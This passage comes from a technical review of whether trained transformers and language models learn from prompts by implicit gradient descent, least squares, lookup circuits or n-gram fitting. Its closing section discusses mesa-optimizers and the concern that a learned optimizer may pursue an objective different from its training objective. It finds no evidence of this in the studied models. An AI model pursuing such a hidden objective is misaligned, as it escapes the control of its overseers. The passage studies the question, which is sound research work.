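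In a test of generality, the true weights, and therefore the labels, were ten times as large as in training, while the inputs were unchanged. The squared error of a 12-layer model rose by a factor of $10^8$. Gradient descent from zero gives weights proportional to the labels, so in exact arithmetic its squared error after a fixed number of steps can rise only by a factor of 100. In the experiment, gradient descent's precision stayed at about the same order of magnitude. The test leaves $X^\top X$ unchanged, so a poorly chosen learning rate can't explain the model's failure.

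Liu and colleagues traced part of the problem to multiplication. Gradient descent and Newton's method need only copying between tokens, linear maps and elementwise multiplication. Two-layer transformers learned the first two with a squared error of about $10^{-8}$. Even eight-layer transformers reached only about $10^{-6}$ on multiplication, and wider layers or more heads didn't help much.

They also prove that a single head of softmax attention cannot square its input exactly. The intuition they give is that softmax can't implement polynomials, and a growth argument makes this concrete. The head's output is a weighted average of the values, so it can't be larger than the largest value. The values are linear in the tokens. If an input number $t$ grows, the output can therefore grow at most in proportion to $t$:

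$$\Big|\sum_j a_j v_j\Big|\;\le\;\max_j|v_j|\;\le\;C\,(1+|t|),$$

where $C$ depends only on the weights and the fixed parts of the prompt. But $t^2$ eventually exceeds any such bound. Restricting $t$ to a short interval doesn't help, because the head's output is an analytic function of $t$, meaning that its values on any interval determine it everywhere. If it equalled $t^2$ on an interval, it would have to equal $t^2$ for all $t$. Squaring is a special case of multiplication, so exact multiplication is impossible too.

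The growth argument also applies to deeper networks. ReLU and GeLU outputs grow at most linearly as well, and layer normalization keeps its output bounded. Stacking these layers can't produce quadratic growth, so adding depth can't make a network square every input exactly.

A network can still approximate products, as in the GeLU formula of Akyürek and colleagues. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding limits that formula to a relative error of about 0.00004, or a squared error of around $10^{-9}$. More elaborate formulas could do better, so the theorem alone doesn't explain why the trained models stopped at $10^{-8}$.

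Liu and colleagues then studied two architectures that use only polynomial operations, linear attention and BaseConv. BaseConv multiplies a linear map of each token by a convolution, which is a weighted sum over other tokens. A single BaseConv layer can carry out each of the three basic operations exactly, and a constant number of layers can take one gradient step. Their hand-built version reached a squared error of $10^{-13}$, and rounding errors hardly accumulated over 100 layers.

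However, BaseConv did no better than the softmax transformers when trained to solve whole regression problems from examples and answers. The researchers therefore simplified the task, giving the model a problem and a current estimate of the solution and training it to output only the gradient.

Even on this task, the loss stopped falling too early. Each training step used a different random batch of problems, and once the error was tiny, the differences between batches obscured which direction would reduce it further. To detect this, Liu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the weight updates computed from different batches. They lowered the learning rate while the similarity was high and raised it when the similarity was low. They also averaged successive updates, which by itself reduced the final error by a factor of up to 100,000.

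With these changes, three-layer models of both kinds learned the gradient to within $10^{-13}$. When applied repeatedly, they solved regression problems with a squared error of about $10^{-12}$. On labels larger than those in training, BaseConv's error grew 10,000 times less than the softmax transformer's. Linear attention did almost as badly on these labels as the softmax transformer, and its estimates eventually diverged. A model can therefore be almost perfectly precise on the training distribution without having learned the general rule, even when its architecture can express that rule exactly.

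The method has not yet produced a single network that solves the whole problem. The most gradient steps that one model learned at once was four, with an error of $10^{-10}$. Deeper models were unstable without layer normalization, but layer normalization made small models more than 1,000 times less precise. The experiments therefore rule out exact gradient descent as a description of the softmax models, but they do not rule out an approximate algorithm that works only within the training range.

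### Inputs and tasks from outside the training range

Hill, Eyre and Creager argue in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (2025) that known regression methods can't explain the models' behavior at all. They trained a 12-layer transformer on noiseless 20-dimensional prompts, with all inputs restricted to a random 10-dimensional subspace. Then they tested it on inputs from this subspace, the 10 dimensions perpendicular to it, and the full space.

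Least squares works equally well in both subspaces, but the transformer did well in the training subspace and badly in the other two tests. In blends of the two kinds of input, its error rose steadily as the unfamiliar part grew. Its errors also didn't match those of a method that ignores the unfamiliar directions and performs least squares on the rest.

Restricting the weight vectors instead of the inputs gave very similar results. In that case, though, we should expect even the best possible predictor for the training tasks to fail. If $w$ was always in one subspace during training, a predictor that makes full use of this fact will assume that it still is.

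Even on familiar inputs, the transformer's error was several orders of magnitude higher than that of least squares once there were enough examples to determine the answer. Hill and colleagues take this as proof that transformers do not emulate least squares. Garg and colleagues had found a similar gap but described the performance as comparable. The gap in their model is small enough for most statistical purposes but far too large for the model to be an exact solver.

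Hill and colleagues also multiplied all the inputs in a prompt by factors from 0.5 to 10. The error of a transformer trained on one input size rose quickly at other sizes. Training on prompts scaled by 1, 2 or 3 substantially reduced this problem. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett report a similar benefit in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023). In their experiments, large nonlinear transformers were more robust to changes in the input distribution than a single layer of linear attention, especially after training on varied input distributions.

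The next table compares these failures, and the one Liu and colleagues found, with what two algorithms would do on noise-free prompts in exact arithmetic.

| Change from the training prompts | Least squares | Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate | Trained softmax transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels ten times as large | exact | squared error 100 times as large | squared error $10^8$ times as large |
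| Inputs several times as large | exact | can diverge | error rises quickly |
| Inputs in an unseen subspace | exact | as accurate as before | fails |

The results of all three changes are evidence against least squares as a general procedure. The second result isn't evidence against gradient descent, because the constructions store the learning rate in their weights and would fail in the same way. The result for the unseen subspace is harder to interpret, because the training loss doesn't depend on how the network reads directions that never occur in training. Inputs in those directions may reach the later layers scrambled, so the model could fail this test even if it runs a sound algorithm on the directions it has learned to read.

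Hill and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the geometry of the activations. For each prompt, they collected the final-layer vectors of all the input tokens and computed the directions in which these vectors were largest overall. The two leading directions were almost identical across familiar prompts but varied across unfamiliar ones. The researchers call the stable pair a "spectral signature". A statistical test based on it accepted 94% of prompts from the training subspace but only 19% of those from the perpendicular one. For a transformer trained on the full space, the test accepted more than 90% of both.

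Prompts with a weaker signature tended to have higher loss (correlation −0.56). Users could therefore use the signature to detect when a model is working outside its training range. It doesn't explain how the model computes its predictions on familiar prompts, and Hill and colleagues say they have not fully worked out how the signature arises during training.

### Learning the tasks or the rule behind them

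A rival approach starts from the training data rather than from a known algorithm. It describes a model by the tasks it expects and the best predictions for those tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on a fixed list of $M$ weight vectors $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(M)}$, with fresh inputs and noise in every prompt. If the model knows that $w$ is on the list, its best estimate is a weighted average:

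$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_l e^{-E_l/2\sigma^2}}\;w^{(i)},\qquad E_i=\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)\top}x_j\big)^2 .$$

Listed vectors that fit the examples better count more. If $w$ is instead drawn from a standard Gaussian, ridge regression with $\lambda=\sigma^2$ gives the best estimate.

These two estimators can agree on some prompts and disagree on others, and they differ clearly only when the prompt uses a weight that isn't in the list. Suppose the list contains only the one-dimensional weights 1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt has four examples with input 1. If all four labels are 1, the list-based estimate is 1.00 and the ridge regression estimate is 0.94. If all four labels are 0.5, the list-based estimate is still 1.00, but the ridge regression estimate falls to 0.47.

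In eight dimensions with up to 16 examples, models trained on a list of up to about 64 weight vectors behaved like the list-based estimator. They did well on tasks from the list and badly on new ones. With longer lists, their predictions moved toward those of ridge regression, and they did much better than the list-based estimator on new tasks.

Raventós and colleagues then increased the amount of training without lengthening the list. When the list was shorter than a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ weight vectors (roughly 16,000 to 33,000), more training brought models closer to the list-based estimator. Above the threshold, more training brought them closer to ridge regression, even though the list-based estimator would have had a lower training loss. The threshold roughly doubled each time the dimension doubled. Penalizing large network weights lowered the threshold, and making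 a small model deeper or wider raised it.

Above the threshold, the model learns the Gaussian distribution from which the researchers drew the list, rather than its training distribution, which contains only the listed vectors. Memorizing the listed vectors imprecisely would not explain this. When Raventós and colleagues replaced each vector with a small Gaussian cloud of the best possible width, the resulting estimator still did worse on new tasks than the transformer.

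Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the change as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorizing the list of training tasks lowers training loss, but storing a longer list takes a more complex network. The researchers model a transformer's predictions as an average of a memorizing and a generalizing predictor, whose weights in the average shift during training. With three fitted parameters, this model predicted transformer outputs almost perfectly in linear regression and two other settings, without using information about the network's internals. It also accounts for transformers that first generalize and later switch to memorizing, after a time that grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

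This account predicts a model's answers but not how it computes them, so it is compatible with the constructions. A transformer could compute ridge regression by Newton's method, gradient descent or another method. The account is also consistent with the match Akyürek and colleagues found between noise level and ridge penalty. It gives no reason to expect accurate predictions far outside the training distribution, where Hill and colleagues found failures.

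In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) connected the two kinds of explanation by tracing circuits inside two-layer transformers. They trained each model on a fixed number of ten-symbol Markov chains instead of regression tasks. A model trained on few chains memorized them. It summarized the whole sequence to recognize the chain, then retrieved the stored transition probabilities. A model trained on many chains formed an induction head that estimated the probabilities from the prompt and also worked on new chains.

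Gibson and colleagues found evidence of two thresholds in the number of chains. The first depends on whether the generalizing or the memorizing circuit develops faster. Between the two thresholds, models generalize for a while and then memorize. The generalizing phase lasted longer and longer as the number of chains approached the second threshold, which suggests that models above it would never switch to memorizing. Gibson and colleagues attribute the second threshold to the limited number of chains that the memorizing circuit can encode.

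They also showed that, in a simplified model, the memorizing circuit can generalize optimally if its layers have suitable sizes. Two transformers could therefore make the same optimal predictions on unseen chains, one by matching symbols with an induction head and the other by decoding a summary of the whole sequence.

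## Do language models learn from prompts in this way?

Von Oswald and colleagues extend their claim beyond regression to transformers trained on "auto-regressive" tasks, in which the model predicts each element of a sequence from the ones before it, as language models do. Their Hypothesis 1 is that such a transformer learns in context by constructing a loss from its prompt and optimizing it with gradient-based methods. They also suggest that language models learn from prompts through mechanisms similar to the ones in their experiments.

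The researchers' evidence comes from small transformers and simple regression problems, and they call it unreasonable to assume that gradient descent on linear models explains the flexibility of large transformers. The hypothesis is also hard to test on text. For the prompt *maison → house, chat → cat, chien →*, it doesn't specify which vectors are the inputs and labels or which loss the model reduces.

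Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) propose in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that putting examples in a language model's prompt works like fine-tuning the model on them, that is, training its weights further.

### Prompting as implicit fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues start from one attention head and remove the softmax. Let $X'$ hold the tokens of the examples and $X$ the tokens of the query text. For a query vector $q$, the head's output splits into two parts:

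$$W_VX(W_KX)^\top q+W_VX'(W_KX')^\top q=(W_0+\Delta W)\,q,\qquad \Delta W=\sum_i (W_Vx_i')(W_Kx_i')^\top .$$

Without any examples, the head would apply $W_0$, and the examples add $\Delta W$. Gradient descent changes a linear layer by a sum of the same form, $\sum_i e_i x_i^\top$, where $e_i$ is the error signal for example $i$. Dai and colleagues therefore call the values $W_Vx_i'$ "meta-gradients" and the whole process implicit fine-tuning.

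This is the fast-weight identity from the first section, and it holds for any weights. $\Delta W$ is a gradient step on the prediction error only if the values contain errors, which the derivation does not ensure. Linear attention with values $v_i$ and keys $k_i$ always takes a gradient step on the loss $-\sum_i v_i^\top Wk_i$, but reducing that loss need not improve any prediction. Reversing the sign of $W_V$ reverses every update, and the identity still holds. The construction of von Oswald and colleagues is a stronger result because it gives specific weights that turn the values into residuals.

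The case for implicit fine-tuning thus depends on the experiments. Dai and colleagues used two GPT-type models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on six text-classification datasets, with up to 32 examples. They fine-tuned only the key and value matrices, in a single pass through the same examples in the same order. They then compared the prompted and fine-tuned models in four ways:

| Measure | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
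|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that prompting also makes | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
| Cosine similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Cosine similarity of the attention scores within the query text | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of the attention to the examples | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random attention |

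The first measure is high partly because prompting was so accurate. On SST-2, a set of movie reviews, the smaller model was right 70.5% of the time without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. With those examples, it was right on 91.8% of the reviews that fine-tuning had corrected, which is no better than its overall accuracy. Prompting raised accuracy by 22 percentage points and fine-tuning by only 3, which is itself evidence against equivalence.

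The similarities in attention output are positive but small. A cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees, and unrelated changes would be at 90. Random changes are also an easy baseline to beat, because prompting and fine-tuning both push the model toward the right answers, so their effects would probably overlap somewhat even if the mechanisms were unrelated.

Dai and colleagues also used the analogy to design a new kind of attention. Momentum speeds up gradient descent by averaging past gradients, so they added a weighted average of past values to the attention output. In models with 350 million parameters, this raised the average accuracy on six few-shot tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. However, the extra term also favors recent tokens, which they note helps language modeling anyway.

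### A comparison with untrained models

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in the measure of attention output. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output vector to length 1 before computing the changes. Let $z$ be the output without examples. Suppose that prompting adds a random vector $r$ and fine-tuning adds an unrelated one, $r'$, each $\sqrt3$ times as long as $z$ and perpendicular to it and to each other. Both new outputs are then twice as long as $z$, and the first change becomes

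$$\frac{z+r}{2\lVert z\rVert}-\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}=\frac{r-z}{2\lVert z\rVert}.$$

The second change is the same with $r'$ in place of $r$. Since both changes contain $-z$, their cosine similarity is $\tfrac14$, even though $r$ and $r'$ have nothing in common. This is higher than both averages Dai and colleagues reported. Removing the scaling lowered the average similarity in the repeated experiment from 0.187 to 0.102.

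Deutch and colleagues compared changes in the attention scores instead of the scores themselves. They also ran both measures on models with random weights. Such models have not acquired the ability to learn from prompts, so a learned algorithm can't explain their results on these measures. The similarity of the attention outputs, averaged over the five datasets in this comparison, was 0.086 for the trained model and 0.088 for the untrained one. It was 0.124 for a model with random weights but trained embeddings and normalization layers.

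The result for attention scores was less clear. The trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15, and the trained model scored higher on three of the five datasets. Deutch and colleagues' conclusion that untrained models do at least as well therefore holds for attention outputs but only partly for attention scores.

Deutch and colleagues also identify a structural problem with implicit fine-tuning. Fine-tuning sends error signals backward through the network, so the update to an early layer depends on all the later ones. But when a model reads a prompt, each layer receives information only from earlier layers. They therefore tested a variant in which every layer makes its own prediction of the next token and updates only itself. On six datasets, this raised the similarity of attention outputs from 0.102 to 0.167 and that of changes in attention scores from 0.267 to 0.336. They caution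 that the variant also makes larger updates, which could explain the improvement.

None of this refutes von Oswald and colleagues, who describe gradient descent on a small model such as $w^\top x$, not on the transformer itself. Deutch and colleagues point out that the two groups use "gradient descent" for very different computations.

### Testing the objections

Shen and colleagues argue against both versions. They first object that language models, unlike the regression models, train on ordinary text. This difference is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that language models use a different algorithm. The next-vector models of von Oswald and colleagues are slightly closer to language models, though they trained only on sequences from linear systems.

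Another objection is that the constructed weights are too sparse to resemble those of real language models. If the inputs and labels were both vectors with 4,096 entries, as in LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in $W_K$ and $W_Q$ would be zero, as would about 75% of those in $W_V$. Shen and colleagues found far fewer near-zero entries in LLaMA-7B and in another language model, GPT-J.

However, sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates. For a one-dimensional input and its label, the construction's key matrix has three zeros among its four entries. Rotating the token coordinates by 45 degrees removes them all:

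$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

As shown earlier, such a rotation need not change what the network computes. A fair test would use a property that rotation doesn't change, such as the number of directions in which a head compares tokens. Shen and colleagues also averaged over whole layers, which would hide a few heads that match the construction among many that don't.

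They also followed GPT-J between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps. Its weights kept changing while its few-shot accuracy stayed about the same, so they conclude that one particular setting of the weights can't explain in-context learning. But many settings implement the same gradient step, and weights that serve other purposes can change without affecting it.

The earlier argument about order is stronger. The order of the examples affects the result of prompting but not of full-batch gradient descent. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight news examples in ten different orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied much more with prompting than with fine-tuning, whether the fine-tuning used all examples at once, small batches, or Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent.

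Deutch and colleagues reply that one can apply gradient descent to the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues did. Causal attention also makes the multilayer construction depend on order. Shen and colleagues meant their comparison with small batches to cover such cases, but they trained for 200 passes through the examples and measured sensitivity only every 20 passes. Repetition removes the effect of order. In the earlier example with inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, one pass of online gradient descent gives the weights $(1.5,-0.5)$ or $(2,0.5)$, depending on the order. These are 1.12 apart, and the distance halves with every further pass, so after 20 passes it is about 0.000002. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about an algorithm that sees each example once.

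Finally, Shen and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning in LLaMA-7B on four datasets: AGNews (news topics), SST-2, and two tests of whether one statement follows from another, CB and RTE. They used one to eight examples and measured accuracy and the ten most probable next tokens. Prompting was generally more accurate, and it improved faster as they added examples. Fine-tuning reached 36% to 49% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 65% to 75%. The most probable tokens also differed more between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders.

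The accuracy gap is good evidence that prompting LLaMA-7B is not equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning. The token comparison is weaker evidence, because Shen and colleagues also found little overlap between most pairs of models fine-tuned with different learning rates and numbers of passes. Low overlap therefore can't show that prompting isn't gradient descent.

To test for a smaller model inside LLaMA-7B, they fine-tuned only the value matrix of one late or one middle layer and found similar gaps. They acknowledge that they could not search all subsets of the weights. A wider search might not help, because the constructed algorithm keeps its updated weights in the activations. The test measures the model's answer to a prompt without examples. In the one-step construction with the query masked out, $W_V$ acts only on the examples, so fine-tuning it could not change that answer.

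### A lookup in three language models

More direct evidence requires tracing the computation inside a language model. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, did this for sentence classification with arbitrary labels. For example, the prompt might label complaints *bar* and compliments *foo*, then ask for the label of a new sentence. The model can't know these labels from its training, so it must learn them from the prompt. Gao and Gao studied three models with three to four billion parameters, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and found the same basic algorithm in each:

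1. About 20 heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the token of the label that follows it. This class serves as a key, and the label's identity as the value.
2. At the end of the prompt, the model computes the class of the new sentence.
3. About 90 heads in the upper layers compare this class with the stored keys and copy the matching labels. Gao and Gao describe these "readers" as induction heads that match classes instead of tokens.
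4. A signal in the network indicates whether any label has occurred more than once. Without it, the readers attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and retrieve little.
5. About two dozen other heads, called "brakes", lower the score of the most recent label, which the readers would otherwise favor.

The head counts are for Qwen3-4B. Gao and Gao tested the steps by copying activations between prompts that differ in one place. They measured the effect on the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. A margin of 2 means the correct label is about seven times as probable as the other.

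In Qwen3-4B, the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 carried 86% of the effect of swapping the two labels throughout a prompt. Replacing one sentence with a sentence of the other class lowered the margin by 2.87, while replacing it with a different sentence of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08. In the eight most selective readers, the effect of changing the sentence's class came through the keys and not the values. Removing 20 readers together lowered the margin by 0.74, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

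Gao and Gao then built the circuit by hand in a three-layer, attention-only transformer. This shows that a transformer can implement the circuit, but not that trained models learn it. The first layer stores the keys and marks repeated labels, the second averages these marks into a gate signal, and the third reads the matching labels. When the prompt repeats its labels, the margin is 0.83. Disabling the repeated-label detector lowers it to 0.39, and adding the gate signal back by hand restores it to 0.84.

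To see what a model would learn through training, Gao and Gao trained a four-layer transformer with 3.4 million parameters on an artificial version of the task. Each "sentence" consisted of three words with exactly one class in common, and the labels were new in every prompt. In all six runs, the model learned to store classes at the label tokens and read them in the last layer, using only one or two readers. None of the runs produced a gate. Gao and Gao suggest that the model didn't need one because retrieving a label was always the right thing to do.

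They then changed the training data so that, when no label repeated, the correct answer was an unpredictable new label. Four of five runs learned this task, and a gate appeared in all four. This is good evidence for why a gate forms in the small model. It also gives a plausible reason for the gate in language models, where most text contains no examples to retrieve.

The named heads account for much of the behavior in the language models, but not all of it. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao replaced the output of all other heads at the end of the prompt with the output from a similar prompt. With 79 heads, the circuit kept about 60% of the margin, and it needed 189 to do at least as well as the full model. The test left the label tokens untouched, so it covers how the model retrieves labels but not how the keys get to the label tokens.

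When the labels are words with relevant meanings, such as *animal* and *food*, the task is partly one of recognition. Gao and Gao compared prompts that used these labels correctly with prompts that swapped them. They found that roughly half of the margin followed the examples and half followed the words' meanings. The second half came largely from outside the circuit.

### Is a lookup different from a gradient step?

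Gao and Gao report no step that resembles gradient descent, but a lookup is similar to a single gradient step. The prediction after one gradient step from zero is a similarity-weighted sum of the labels, while a softmax lookup gives a weighted average. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads are a special case of learning by gradient descent.

The algorithms differ clearly only from the second gradient step onward, when the values should be residuals instead of labels. In the traced circuit, the values contain the label's identity. This makes repeated gradient steps unlikely for this task, but Gao and Gao did not look specifically for residuals.

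Prompts in which several features compete would be a better test. Suppose a prompt has six examples whose labels always match their sentiment. Topic matches the label in five of them, and sentence length matches it in a different five. If each feature and label is coded as 1 or −1, one gradient step gives sentiment, topic and length weights in the ratio 6 : 4 : 4. When a new sentence's sentiment points to one label and its topic and length point to the other, the prediction follows topic and length, because $4+4>6$. With $\eta=0.5$, gradient descent gives the wrong label after two steps but the right one from the third step on. Least squares gives the right label immediately because it puts all the weight on sentiment.

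A lookup that compares sentences on all three features equally would also give the wrong answer here. Comparing only sentiment would give the right one, but another part of the network would have to select that feature. Gao and Gao's results suggest this selection has limits. For instance, their models never learned rules based on the third letter of a word, and no linear probe could find such features in the activations at the end of the prompt. The prompt can assign new labels to features the model already computes, much as the attention layer does in the construction with a feed-forward network.

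Gao and Gao limit their account to a task with two classes, short sentences, single-token labels and at most twelve examples. A language model could retrieve labels in this task and still fit a regression when given a list of numbers.

### Predicting sequences with hidden states

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to regression. A hidden Markov model has an unseen state that changes at random and determines the probability of each visible symbol. Predicting the next symbol well can require evidence from many earlier ones. The researchers gave sequences from 75 hidden Markov models to 12 language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, without fine-tuning. The language models' predictions generally approached the best possible ones as the sequences grew longer.

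No single known algorithm matched these predictions in every case. The researchers narrowed the candidates to three kinds:

- *Linear n-gram* methods fit a linear function of the last $n$ symbols.
- *Nonlinear n-gram* methods do the same with combinations of those symbols.
- *Spectral* methods estimate how the hidden state evolves from counts of single symbols, pairs and triples.

They constructed transformers for all three, including one that runs gradient descent on n-gram features.

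For each layer of Qwen3-1.7B, they then reduced the activations to a few main directions and trained a linear probe to predict a quantity that one of the algorithms would compute. To check whether the model uses that quantity, they changed the activations so that the probe would output the value for a different sequence. If it does, the model's prediction should change to match.

When the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, a probe could easily recover the bigram prediction, which depends only on the last symbol, but changing that prediction had almost no effect on the output. Changing the linear n-gram prediction did shift the output, both in this setting and when the last symbol nearly revealed the hidden state. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the probes recovered the probabilities of the hidden states, but even replacing a layer's entire activation vector at that position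 did not steer the output.

These results suggest that Qwen3-1.7B uses something like an n-gram predictor fitted to the prompt, but they don't show how it does the fitting. The n-gram prediction is $W_tz_t$, where $z_t$ encodes the recent symbols and $W_t$ holds the fitted weights. The researchers changed $W_tz_t$, but any accurate model should contain something close to its own prediction. They also decoded $W_t$ from the activations but did not report changing it. Their linear n-gram class includes both online gradient descent and ridge regression, so the experiments don't distinguish between them. The paper therefore goes beyond its evidence when it calls the model's strategy "gradient-descent-like".

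Together, the two studies from 2026 make it plausible that language models use different algorithms for different prompts. Neither tested prompts with numerical inputs and labels, which would be the closest match to the regression experiments, and neither looked at models with more than 8 billion parameters.

### Are these models mesa-optimizers?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer". The researchers regard a learning algorithm as an optimizer because it searches through possible parameters for ones that perform well. If training produces a network that itself runs an optimization algorithm, the training algorithm is the base optimizer and the network is the mesa-optimizer. An ordinary image classifier is not a mesa-optimizer merely because training optimized it. They worry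 that a mesa-optimizer may pursue a different objective from the one used in training, so the safety properties of the base optimizer may not carry over to it.

Von Oswald and colleagues say that their trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers", and in their later paper they call the loss on the prompt's data the "mesa-objective". *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* presents its theorem about training a one-layer model as verifying the mesa-optimization hypothesis.

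Whether the term "mesa-optimizer" fits depends on how much search one requires. A network that takes many gradient steps, each based on the remaining error, searches for weights that fit the prompt. A single step from zero is harder to call a search, because it only adds up products of inputs and labels and never checks how good the result is. "Weighted sum of labels" describes it just as accurately. The term fits even less well if the only basis for it is Dai and colleagues' identity, which applies to every layer of linear attention and would therefore make even an untrained network a mesa-optimizer.

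Good predictions don't settle the question either. The layer in Xue and colleagues' theorem predicts perfectly on its training prompts, although its update rule would converge to the wrong weights if it continued. The lookup that Gao and Gao traced adapts to its examples without evaluating alternative solutions, so it is not a mesa-optimizer if that term requires a search. An n-gram predictor would count only if the model searched for weights that fit well, and the hidden-Markov experiments don't show whether it does.

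Even a transformer that runs many gradient steps would be a mild case of what Hubinger and colleagues describe. Its objective is to fit the data in one prompt, and the fitted weights disappear when the prompt ends. An objective that suits the training data can still be wrong for a new task, as when the models trained on dynamical systems also fitted the false pairs in regression prompts. That objective still concerned prediction, and the experiments give no evidence of a model that pursues goals beyond its prompt.
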